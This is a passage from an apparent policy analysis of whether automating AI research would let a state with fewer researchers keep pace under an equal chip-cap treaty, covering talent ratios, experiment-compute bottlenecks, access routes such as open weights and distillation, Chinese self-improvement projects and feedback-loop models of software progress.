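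There is no evidence that AI runs the whole research cycle at a leading company. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, quoted by Mowshowitz, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and coming close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Trends in the share of work done by AI can mislead, though, because the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest for AI.

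All these inside figures come from American companies, so they can't show how far Chinese laboratories had got.

### Better measures, and what experts dispute

Existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and leave out much of the research process, such as finding and prioritising ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a set of measures to be used together. Some track what AI can do, including trials that compare people working with and without it. Others track what happens inside companies, such as how researchers spend their time, how many researchers the company employs, how it allocates compute and how much of its research budget goes to capital rather than labour. A company that spent ever more on compute while its research staff shrank would probably be replacing people with AI, even if its benchmark scores looked ordinary.

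Companies could track several of these at little cost, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up systems for confidential reporting. Compute distribution would be the most useful for judging parity under a cap, since it could show how many chips each side was using to run automated researchers, though not how good those researchers were. Anthropic's decision to drop METR's planned compute check suggests that companies may also be reluctant to let outsiders verify the figures.

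Better data might still leave experts divided. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a day and a half of private discussion with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress that levelled off much earlier. Some observers compare AI tools to earlier aids such as modern programming languages, which made programmers faster without setting off explosive progress.

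The two groups differed in their assumptions about how AI research works, so the same evidence could fit both views. The first group could see METR's finding of a doubled pace as the start of an acceleration that feeds on itself, while the second could see it as a large but temporary gain from automating the easiest work, after which the remaining human tasks will hold progress back. One year of data can't settle which is right, and the evidence that might help most, on bottlenecks at Anthropic, is among the material the company redacted.

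The participants nevertheless broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration was possible and that governments should prepare for it. Toner and colleagues warn that it could happen in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside them. Companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so a rival state might not learn of the acceleration until it was well advanced.

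## Whether automation closes a gap in research talent

According to the equalising argument, automated researchers can make up for a shortage of human ones if both states have the same chips. Suppose a treaty allows State A and State B a million chips each, but State A has 10,000 human researchers and State B has 1,000. If each state's chips can do the work of 50,000 human researchers, State A has the equivalent of 60,000 researchers and State B has the equivalent of 51,000. State A then has less than 1.2 times as many as State B, down from ten times as many.

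| Researcher-equivalents from chips, each state | State A's total | State B's total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 2,000 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 1.8 |
| 50,000 | 60,000 | 51,000 | 1.18 |
| 500,000 | 510,000 | 501,000 | 1.02 |

State A has 9,000 more researchers than State B in every row, but that difference is a shrinking share of the total. Much of the narrowing in the ratio comes early, as adding 8,000 researcher-equivalents to each side would bring it down to two to one.

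### Talent counted in chips

If a copy of the model needs four chips and does as much work as one person, 36,000 chips can do the work of 9,000 researchers. State B could make up its whole shortage of researchers by moving 3.6% of its chip allowance from other work to research. If its engineers then learned to run each copy on a tenth of the hardware, it would need only 3,600 chips. Without automation, State B would have to train or recruit 9,000 people, which could take many years.

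If chips can do the work of researchers, each side gives up something different by signing. State A may have spent decades building its universities and attracting scientists, but under an equal cap that advantage would only match the work of a few per cent of the permitted chips. Cheating would also bring a larger gain. At four chips per copy, 100,000 undeclared chips could do the work of 25,000 researchers, 25 times State B's human workforce.

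### Equal numbers and unequal quality

The argument assumes that AI can do AI research, which was partly true by late 2026, though people still chose the directions. It also assumes that more chips bring more research labour, which is true, but with diminishing returns for both people and machines. If effective labour rises with the number of researchers to the power of 0.6, as Davidson and Houlden assume, State A's original advantage in effective labour was only about four to one, and adding 50,000 researcher-equivalents to each side would reduce it to 1.1 to one.

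Having equal chips under the treaty doesn't make State B's automated researchers as good as State A's. If State B's systems did half as much work per chip, it would have 26,000 researcher-equivalents in total against State A's 60,000, a ratio of 2.3 to one. If they did a tenth as much, it would have 6,000, and the ratio would be ten to one again.

In this simple sum, automation narrows the gap only if the follower's AI is proportionally closer to the leader's than its human workforce is. State B has a tenth as many people, so it gains ground if its systems do more than a tenth as much per chip. A state with half as many people would need systems more than half as good. The follower's mediocre AI can therefore shrink a very large talent gap but could widen a small one. As the automated workforce grows, the ratio between the two states approaches the ratio between their AI systems, however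 many people each employs.

### What people might still add

State A's larger human team might also direct its AI better. With 50,000 copies on each side, State A has five for each human researcher and State B has 50. If one person can usefully direct only ten, State A can use all 50,000 copies but State B can use only 10,000. State A's advantage in total researchers, human and AI, is then about 5.5 to one, and State B has chips it can't use for research labour.

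How serious this is depends on what directing the agents involves. At Zhipu, a Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, people still set the goals, build the tests that give agents feedback and review every high-risk change, according to AI普瑞斯's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). A small team can write a test once for any number of agents to use. Reviewing risky changes is harder to scale, because more agents produce more changes to review.

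Judgement about which problems to pursue might remain scarce and depend on humans for longer. But having ten times as many researchers wouldn't give State A ten times as much judgement. If both states drew their researchers from the same pool and ability followed a normal distribution, the best of State A's 10,000 would on average be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of State B's 1,000 about 3.2. That difference could still matter a good deal if small differences in ability at the top produce large differences in results. AI may also acquire judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn found in *TasteVal* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight research tasks. State B would then need a model with similar judgement, so the gap would again depend on model quality.

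Practical know-how is another possible obstacle, since some of what makes a laboratory productive may be its engineers' knowledge and private tools rather than its model. *姚顺雨在混元的取舍* (董, 2026) recounts an example that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave in November. Late in his doctorate, Yao tried training a 13-billion-parameter model on examples from ReAct, a method he had proposed. The results were so poor that he doubted his research judgement. He later realised that the model's size might have been an important reason. A team without experience of larger models could easily abandon a good idea after such a result, however many automated researchers it had.

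Zhipu's experience suggests that engineers can pass on some of this know-how, with effort. Its agents tended to get stuck because they didn't know why performance had dropped and a full test took hours, and rarely because they couldn't write the code. Engineers therefore built quick, narrow checks that showed whether a calculation was right, where the time was going and which option ran faster. With these, an agent traced one delay in moving data and cut the overhead from more than 30% to less than 1%. It made another routine run 1.71 times as fast using an idea from existing code libraries.

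Published methods spread in a similar way. The preview version of Tencent's Hy4 model, released in August, uses techniques from DeepSeek, Zhipu and ByteDance (字母榜, *Hy4Preview，更“姚顺雨”了*, 2026). But a lab that is behind can't copy methods its rivals keep secret.

### Access to automated researchers

A state that can't build a good automated researcher can try to get one from its rival. The ways of doing this differ in what they provide and in how easily the rival can block them.

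| Route | What the follower gets | Whose chips do the research | How the leader can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The full released model | The follower's | By not publishing the next model |
| Distillation | An imitation of a model it can query | The follower's | By blocking accounts or withholding the model |
| Renting | The leader's model, while access lasts | The leader's | By withdrawing access |
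| Theft | A full copy, perhaps of an unreleased model | The follower's | Only by preventing the theft |

The argument that automation equalises research talent is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone with enough chips can run the same model, adapt it and keep it for good. Tencent's *Terminal-RSI* project in October started with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from its competitor Alibaba. According to 字母榜's *用阿里当基座，腾讯混元实现了“小RSI”* (2026), that model scored 0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long command-line tasks. *Terminal-RSI* (2026) reports that it scored 19.84% after Tencent's training, about the same as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 19.70%.

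But a model's owner decides whether to publish its weights, and may stop publishing when the model becomes most useful to a rival. Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), though the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes it as an open-weight model. Tencent said in November that it would release Hy4's weights within days (Tencent, 2026), but Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private.

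Open weights can also help the leader. American companies can study and run the Chinese models, while Chinese companies can't download the best American ones. *America First*, a 2026 essay, notes that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that are now central to American models.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can save it much of the work of preparing data and discovering what good answers look like. Anthropic alleges that Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this, and that it helps explain why they remain close to the frontier. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants the US government to restrict them further, so its account needs independent support. According to *America First*, outputs from American models probably do explain part of Chinese progress,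 but nobody has reliably measured how much.

A laboratory can distil only from a model it can query. If the leading state kept its best automated researchers inside its own companies, the follower could copy only older or weaker systems. *America First* explicitly speculates that American companies could slow Chinese progress by slowing their own public releases while preserving their lead internally. If they did so under an equal cap, the follower's AI could fall further behind without either state breaking the treaty.

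A follower can also rent the leader's model. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories already use American models as tools in their own AI research. A rented model runs on the leader's chips, so it could add to the follower's research workforce without using any of the follower's chip allowance, unless the treaty counted rented use against it. But the follower would depend on the leader's permission.

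Stealing the leader's model would remove that dependence. But the follower would still need software to run the model efficiently, and would have to steal again or do its own research to keep up with later versions. One theft could make the two states' automated researchers equal for a time, but it wouldn't by itself make them improve equally fast.

### The American withdrawal of June 2026

The US government can quickly cut off access to hosted models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Users got them back on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A laboratory that relied on those models for research labour would have lost it for 19 days, but the withdrawal would not have affected a laboratory running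 downloaded weights.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 also gave a Chinese competitor, Zhipu, a rare opportunity to raise money, according to a June 24 report (Dina, 2026, *Zhipu share sale*). Zhipu kept to its two-month schedule, releasing GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Nineteen days is too short to show how much Chinese laboratories depend on American models, but the episode gave any state that relies on foreign models for automated research a reason to develop its own.

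### What Chinese laboratories are building

Chinese developers were openly working on self-improving AI by then. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). In November, Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, had called recursive self-improvement a critical path to artificial general intelligence and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight.

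Zhipu has described the most practical example. In September it moved GLM-5.3-Flash, a version of its model, onto a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. 吕's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026) reports that the work took two weeks and that an agent running on GLM-5.3 did most of it. By the end, the system handled 3.2 times as much work as at the start. 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026) reports that the system's cost per token came close to that of mainstream Nvidia hardware.

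A capped state could use a gain like this to run more copies of its model. But a mature system might gain much less, because Zhipu started from a first version on unfamiliar hardware, where large efficiency gains are presumably easier to find. Tang said that the smallest loop of self-improvement now existed but the full version was still far off. Zhipu raised about $5 billion in September. *335亿！智谱拿下新融资，押注RSI* (陈, 2026) reports that about 60% of it will go to Zhipu's next models, research on models that train themselves, and computing infrastructure.

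Tencent has used AI more widely in developing its models. The company says it used the Hy4 preview in the model's own development, including work on training methods, data, evaluation and low-level chip code. In July it released Hyra-1.0, an agent that repeatedly proposes and tests improvements. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯发布科学发现智能体Hyra-1.0* (2026) reports that Hyra beat the public records on three AI-development tasks. In one, a race to train a small language model to a set standard, Hyra cut the time to 76.4 seconds. All three tasks are scored automatically, so the results are weak evidence that Hyra could choose a worthwhile research direction.

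In *Terminal-RSI*, the model attempts tasks, keeps only the attempts that pass every check and turns them into written instructions. Another agent checks the instructions for leaked answers, and the model then uses them to retry each task in a fresh environment. Tencent tested the method on only one size of model, so it may not work as well on a much larger one. Tencent also didn't repeat the training from different random starting points.

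*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap by 35 Chinese researchers, sets out five levels of AI self-improvement. The researchers come from leading universities and technology companies, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) explains the levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people have designed, and at Level 2 it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4 it also decides what to learn next and how to adapt once in use. At Level 5 it can redesign the improvement process itself.

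The researchers placed 75.4% of 491 papers in the lowest two of these levels and 5.9% in the highest. They consider sustained gains from one model generation to the next an open problem. Their levels describe how much control the AI has, not how fast or how well it works, so a Level 5 system could still do research slowly or badly.

None of these projects provides a figure comparable to METR's estimate for Anthropic. They show that Chinese laboratories can build agents that do useful AI research, but not how much research those agents do per chip.

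### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The available estimates put Chinese models months rather than years behind American ones. Anthropic reported in May that American models were at least several months ahead, but called such estimates uncertain. *America First*, written after the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model, also describes a lag of only months.

Test results vary too much to give a more exact figure. GLM-5.3, which 陈 describes as the highest-ranked Chinese model on one broad index in September, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on well-protected software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. But GLM-5.2 had scored only 24.4% two months earlier, and Zhipu achieved the entire improvement by further training the same base model. Easier tests can also hide a gap. Tencent's small *Terminal-RSI* model scored slightly higher than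 OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but lower on the harder 4.0 version.

A lack of talent doesn't seem to be the main reason for China's lag. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but are held back by limited computing power. Tencent's managers said in November that tighter restrictions on advanced chips might delay the company's next model. The example of ten researchers to one therefore fits a small state facing a large one better than it fits China and the United States. An equal cap would itself remove much of China's hardware disadvantage, though American companies would start with any better methods they had already discovered using more chips.

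Automation could still help a state that really did have a tenth as many researchers to narrow the gap, even if its AI lagged by months. Suppose its AI is six months behind and each state has enough chips to run 50,000 copies of the leader's model. If methods improve threefold a year and the lag reduces research per chip in proportion, the leader ends up with about twice as much research labour, down from ten times as much. If methods improve 60-fold a year, the top of the range that Barnett cites, the leader has about eight times as much. Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Even at the threefold rate, a 24-month lead would leave the leader with about nine times as much research labour, almost the same advantage as before automation.

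## How far a fixed supply of experiment compute limits extra labour

A state with nine or ten times as much research labour as its rival doesn't necessarily make progress nine or ten times as fast, because researchers have to test their ideas and most tests need chips. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 100 experiments a week. If its automated workforce grows tenfold, it will have many more ideas to choose from and can plan each experiment more carefully. But it can still run only 100 a week, unless it makes them smaller or stops failing ones early. Beyond some point, extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

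A state at its cap can't buy more chips to run more experiments, so it matters a great deal how far labour can make up for the experiments it can't run.

### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

*Y* = [*αL*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*K*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is the pace of research progress, *L* is research labour and *K* is experiment compute. In the earlier formula for automated researchers, *K* stood for all of a state's chips, but here it covers only those that run experiments. The weight *α* sets the relative importance of labour. The calculations below set *α* to 0.5 and present labour, experiment compute and pace to 1 each, so *Y* = 10 means ten times the present pace.

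The parameter *ρ* determines how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a cost-minimising laboratory will use about *σ*% more compute per worker.

When *ρ* is above zero, labour can replace experiments fairly easily. When *ρ* is zero, the formula becomes *L*^*α* × *K*^(1 − *α*). With *α* at 0.5, the pace rises with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumed when estimating Anthropic's gain, and has no upper limit.

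When *ρ* is below zero, there is a ceiling. Raising a very large number to a negative power gives a number close to zero, so as *L* grows, the term *αL*^*ρ* shrinks away. What remains is [(1 − *α*)*K*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), which simplifies to:

ceiling = (1 − *α*)^(1/*ρ*) × *K*

With *K* = 1, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32 at *ρ* = −0.2 and 0.5^(−2.5) ≈ 5.7 at *ρ* = −0.4. At *ρ* = −0.4, even an unlimited number of automated researchers could not make progress six times as fast as it is now. The ceiling is proportional to *K*, so a state could double it by doubling its experiment compute.

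### A tenfold labour lead on equal chips

Suppose States A and B each have experiment compute of 1, but State A has research labour of 100 and State B has 10.

| *ρ* | *σ* | Ceiling on pace | State A's pace | State B's pace | State A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 times |
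| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 times |

The tighter the bottleneck, the less State A gains from its lead in automated labour. If *ρ* is negative, State A's advantage also shrinks as both workforces grow. Suppose each state multiplies its labour by 100, so that State A has 10,000 and State B has 1,000. State A's advantage then falls from 2.2 times to 1.5 times at *ρ* = −0.2, and from 1.6 times to 1.1 times at *ρ* = −0.4. At *ρ* = 0, it stays at 3.2 times.

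But a tight bottleneck makes extra chips more valuable. At *ρ* = −0.4, doubling State A's labour from 100 to 200 would raise its pace by about 9%, while doubling its experiment compute would raise it by about 80%. At *ρ* = 0, either step would add 41%. A secret cluster of chips for experiments would therefore matter most when the bottleneck is tight, which is also when a lead in labour matters least.

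A state could also move some of its permitted chips from running automated researchers to running experiments. Suppose an even split is best at first, and engineers then learn to run ten times as many researchers on each chip. At *ρ* = −0.4, the best split becomes about one-third for researchers and two-thirds for experiments. But the pace of research is then only about 7% higher than it would be with an even split.

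### What four laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* for AI research using data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and they measured how much more compute per employee the companies used in response.

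Whitfill and Wu's first version gave a *σ* of 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace experiment compute. Their second version accounted for the growth of AI models, because a test on a small model may not show whether a method will work on a much larger one. It replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, and gave a *σ* of −0.10. In theory, *σ* can't be negative, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

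Both versions are meant to explain why wages were a falling share of the companies' spending. In the first, compute was getting cheaper, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, as they would if compute could replace staff. The second uses the price of a single near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because frontier models grew so fast. In this version, companies were spending a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which makes sense if they couldn't do without it.

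State A would progress about 7.7 times as fast as State B under the first estimate, and no faster than State B under the second.

The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect *σ* if the true ratio was the same every year, but it could if the true ratio changed over time. This problem matters most for the second version, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The headcounts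 also include staff who did no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Whether factories are a good guide

Without a reliable estimate for AI research, both sides have argued from other industries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a bottleneck is likely. Among the software fields it compares, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress in software, each about three- to fourfold a year. That would be surprising if experiments mattered little, though it doesn't show that experiments are hard to replace. Programmers have also automated much of their own work, with only modest effects on the pace of research.

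Epoch AI uses an estimate from American manufacturing that *σ* between labour and capital, such as machinery, is 0.7, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4. It argues that if AI research were similar, progress from AI improving its own software would stall before efficiency rose tenfold. But it acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, and that *σ* could be 1 or more.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that factories are a poor guide. Economists' estimates of *ρ* run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit AI progress to between roughly two and 100 times its present pace. These estimates often come from data in which labour per unit of capital varied only about twofold, whereas an automated workforce might grow a thousandfold. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but not to expect a weaker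 bottleneck, since the true value could be higher or lower.

Other parts of the reply do favour a weaker limit. Most estimates cover short periods, and those for longer periods tend to be closer to zero, possibly because firms eventually reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. Forethought suggests that fast automated researchers might do this in days or weeks. They could do so only if there were good ways to learn from fewer experiments, and much of the dispute is over whether there are.

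The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much progress would speed up if everyone in a laboratory became as good as its best employee. Their median guess was a factor of six, which is above the ceiling of 5.7 at *ρ* = −0.4, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

Forethought considers a ceiling below ten implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so it puts *ρ* most likely between −0.2 and 0. This estimate rests on an intuition about what unlimited labour could achieve, so it won't persuade someone who doesn't share that intuition. Forethought also argues that the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labour has grown more than about a thousandfold. But by the formula, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 32 times as fast at *ρ* = 0 and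 only about ten times as fast at *ρ* = −0.2.

Despite its objections, Forethought gives only a 10% to 40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. So the two sides may disagree less about the likely outcome than about the reasoning.

### Getting more from each experiment

Another of Forethought's arguments matters more for parity. Researchers need chips only to get experimental results, and a laboratory whose methods become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips.

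A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that better methods don't let a laboratory run more of them. The laboratory will use the same methods to train a better frontier model on all its chips, so a realistic test will still take the same share of those chips. Forethought responds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is strong evidence against a *σ* of zero, but weaker evidence against a mild bottleneck, because laboratories also hired many more researchers over that period, and the extra researchers may have made up for the missing experiments.

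A laboratory can also choose its experiments better. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill in 20 models in *TasteVal*. Each model designs experiments and interprets the results, but the same coding agent runs every experiment, so coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. A model that matches the score of the best expert attempt at a task with half the experiment compute counts as twice as good.

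The benchmark is small, and nobody knows whether skill on it carries over to the largest experiments. If it does, two states whose AI systems differ in this skill will learn different amounts from the same number of chips. If State A learns as much from one hour of chip time as State B learns from two, the effect is the same as doubling State A's experiment compute. At *ρ* = −0.4, its advantage over State B rises from 1.6 to 2.9 times. A leader whose AI is better at choosing what to test can therefore still pull ahead, even when an experiment bottleneck limits what it gains from a larger workforce.

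### Estimates from 2026

The newer estimates mostly assume a value for *ρ*. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This is the formula at *ρ* = 0, with slightly more weight on labour. With equal compute, a tenfold lead in labour would make progress about 3.5 times as fast.

Tadepalli reasons that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this would reduce AI's share of the company's recent acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but compute for experiments is a separate use. If Tadepalli is right, a developer whose chips were capped would have gained considerably less from the same AI systems. However, Tadepalli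 infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the company's actual spending could have been different.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic. The same caution applies to this finding, because a company that can add chips may avoid a bottleneck that a state under a chip cap would soon reach.

*My picture of the present in AI* gives less weight to labour. It informally estimates that AI had made engineering work about 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. If the pace of progress rises with a fixed power of engineering speed, that power is about 0.3, and making engineering ten times as fast would only double the pace. But engineering is one part of research labour, so better ideas and judgement might add more.

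OpenAI's use of its chips suggests that it increasingly considers automated labour worth the compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. They think spending on this coding was probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. If it keeps rising, the figures could become quite informative, because a laboratory limited by experiments should eventually stop adding automated researchers and use its next chips for experiments.

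*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) leaves out experiments. Its model uses compute only to run automated researchers, so its results can't show whether a shortage of experiments would hold those researchers back.

### Cheap discoveries and gains that need scale

Past discoveries are another source of evidence, because researchers often reported the hardware they used. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, and about half with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model by current standards. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used one machine with eight older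 chips.

A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation in total, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without a full training run. Some still needed many chips at once, such as a method for spreading training over a large cluster, which took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the total computation needed rose about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation would use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A state with 300,000 H100s for experiments could run 300 projects of that size at once. A cap that generous would limit how many ideas a state could test, but would rarely prevent it from testing any particular one. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight.

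These figures cover only the experiments in published papers, so they omit most failed attempts, later tests on larger models and anything companies kept secret. Researchers under a cap might also use less compute than their predecessors by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner. The count also weights every innovation equally. If the half that needed less compute to develop saved little computation and the other half saved a great deal, a tight cap would prevent far more than half of the progress.

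In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known innovations from small models to measure how much each had improved training efficiency. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, whereas an earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their effects also overlapped, so multiplying the separate effects gave a 21.7-fold gain, but together the innovations produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

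Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger training runs. In one comparison, the transformer was about eight times as efficient as LSTMs, an older type of network, and 29 times as efficient when the models had to reach a higher standard, which took more computation. Extrapolating to the computation that notable models used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to early transformers raised efficiency by a factor of about 350. This switch and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct, measured on a log scale. Their largest test models had only 29 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), so the extrapolation is very long, and small errors in the trend would change the result considerably.

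If the pattern holds, an equal cap would slow both states in two ways. Neither could get the extra gains from training on ever more computation. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers might overlook some valuable ideas, because an idea that helps only in a large run can look unimpressive in a small test. Both effects would reduce what State A could achieve with its larger workforce. The transformer is consistent with both studies, as it took little compute to invent but delivered most of its value in much larger runs.

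This slowdown may be smaller than past experience suggests, though. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found so many methods that work best in large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. Under a cap, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size. Nobody knows how many such methods there are, because few leading laboratories have had to search for them.

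### Tests that could settle the question

A company could test this most directly by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and experiment compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this test but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the number of AI researchers on each team instead of the number of people. The company could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice as much of both, which would be cheaper still.

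The survey could show how much labour and compute each matter now, but probably not how much compute would limit progress as labour grows. According to the formula, doubling labour raises the pace by 41% at *ρ* = 0, 40% at *ρ* = −0.2 and 38% at *ρ* = −0.4. No manager could judge such small differences. With 100 times the labour, the pace would be ten, six or about four times the present one, respectively, and even a rough experiment would be enough to distinguish these. A company could hardly hire 100 times as many people for a trial, but it could run 100 times as many AI researchers on a small project. It would then have to repeat the trial with larger models, because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on whether the need for experiments grows with the size of frontier models.

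## Whether an early lead grows when both sides have the same chips

A fixed supply of experiment compute limits how much a state gains from extra researchers at any one time, but there is disagreement about what happens over time. If better AI keeps producing better AI on the same chips, the state that automates AI research first might pull further ahead every month without breaking the cap.

### A feedback loop on fixed hardware

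Forethought illustrates the loop with a simple model. One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. The discoveries in two papers halve the computation each researcher needs, so the same chips can then run two researchers, who together write two papers a month. The next halving takes more papers because the easiest ideas are gone, but it takes more time than the first only if it needs more than four papers.

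| Papers needed for successive doublings of efficiency | Months each doubling takes | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Stays steady |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Accelerates |

The workforce doubles each time, so progress accelerates only if the work needed for the next doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

Economists measure this with the returns to software research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers share that work, so it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. Every doubling takes the same time when *r* is 1, and less time than the one before when *r* is above 1. The second case is called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because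 AI improves its own software while hardware stays fixed.

A feedback loop can bring a lot of progress even as it slows down. Suppose software doubles in the first month after AI takes over all AI research. Forethought calculates that if *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Despite this slowdown, software improves about 30-fold in ten months. If *r* is 3, the next four doublings take only 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

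A fuller model of research on constant compute includes experiments. Better methods then make automated researchers more productive and let the same chips run more experiments. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas works against both gains. If *A* is the stock of methods, the pace of progress is proportional to *A*^(*x* + *y* − *z*), where *x* is the gain to researchers, *y* the gain to experiments and *z* the growing difficulty. Progress is explosive if *x* + *y* − *z* is greater than 1. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, if labour can't easily replace compute, progress is explosive only if ideas get so much easier to find that it would be explosive even with a fixed human workforce.

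### Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. For image recognition, Forethought cites a median of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimate is 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Forethought's best guess for AI software is 1 to 4, which it reduces to 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays constant.

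Davidson and Houlden settle on 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, after a series of adjustments:

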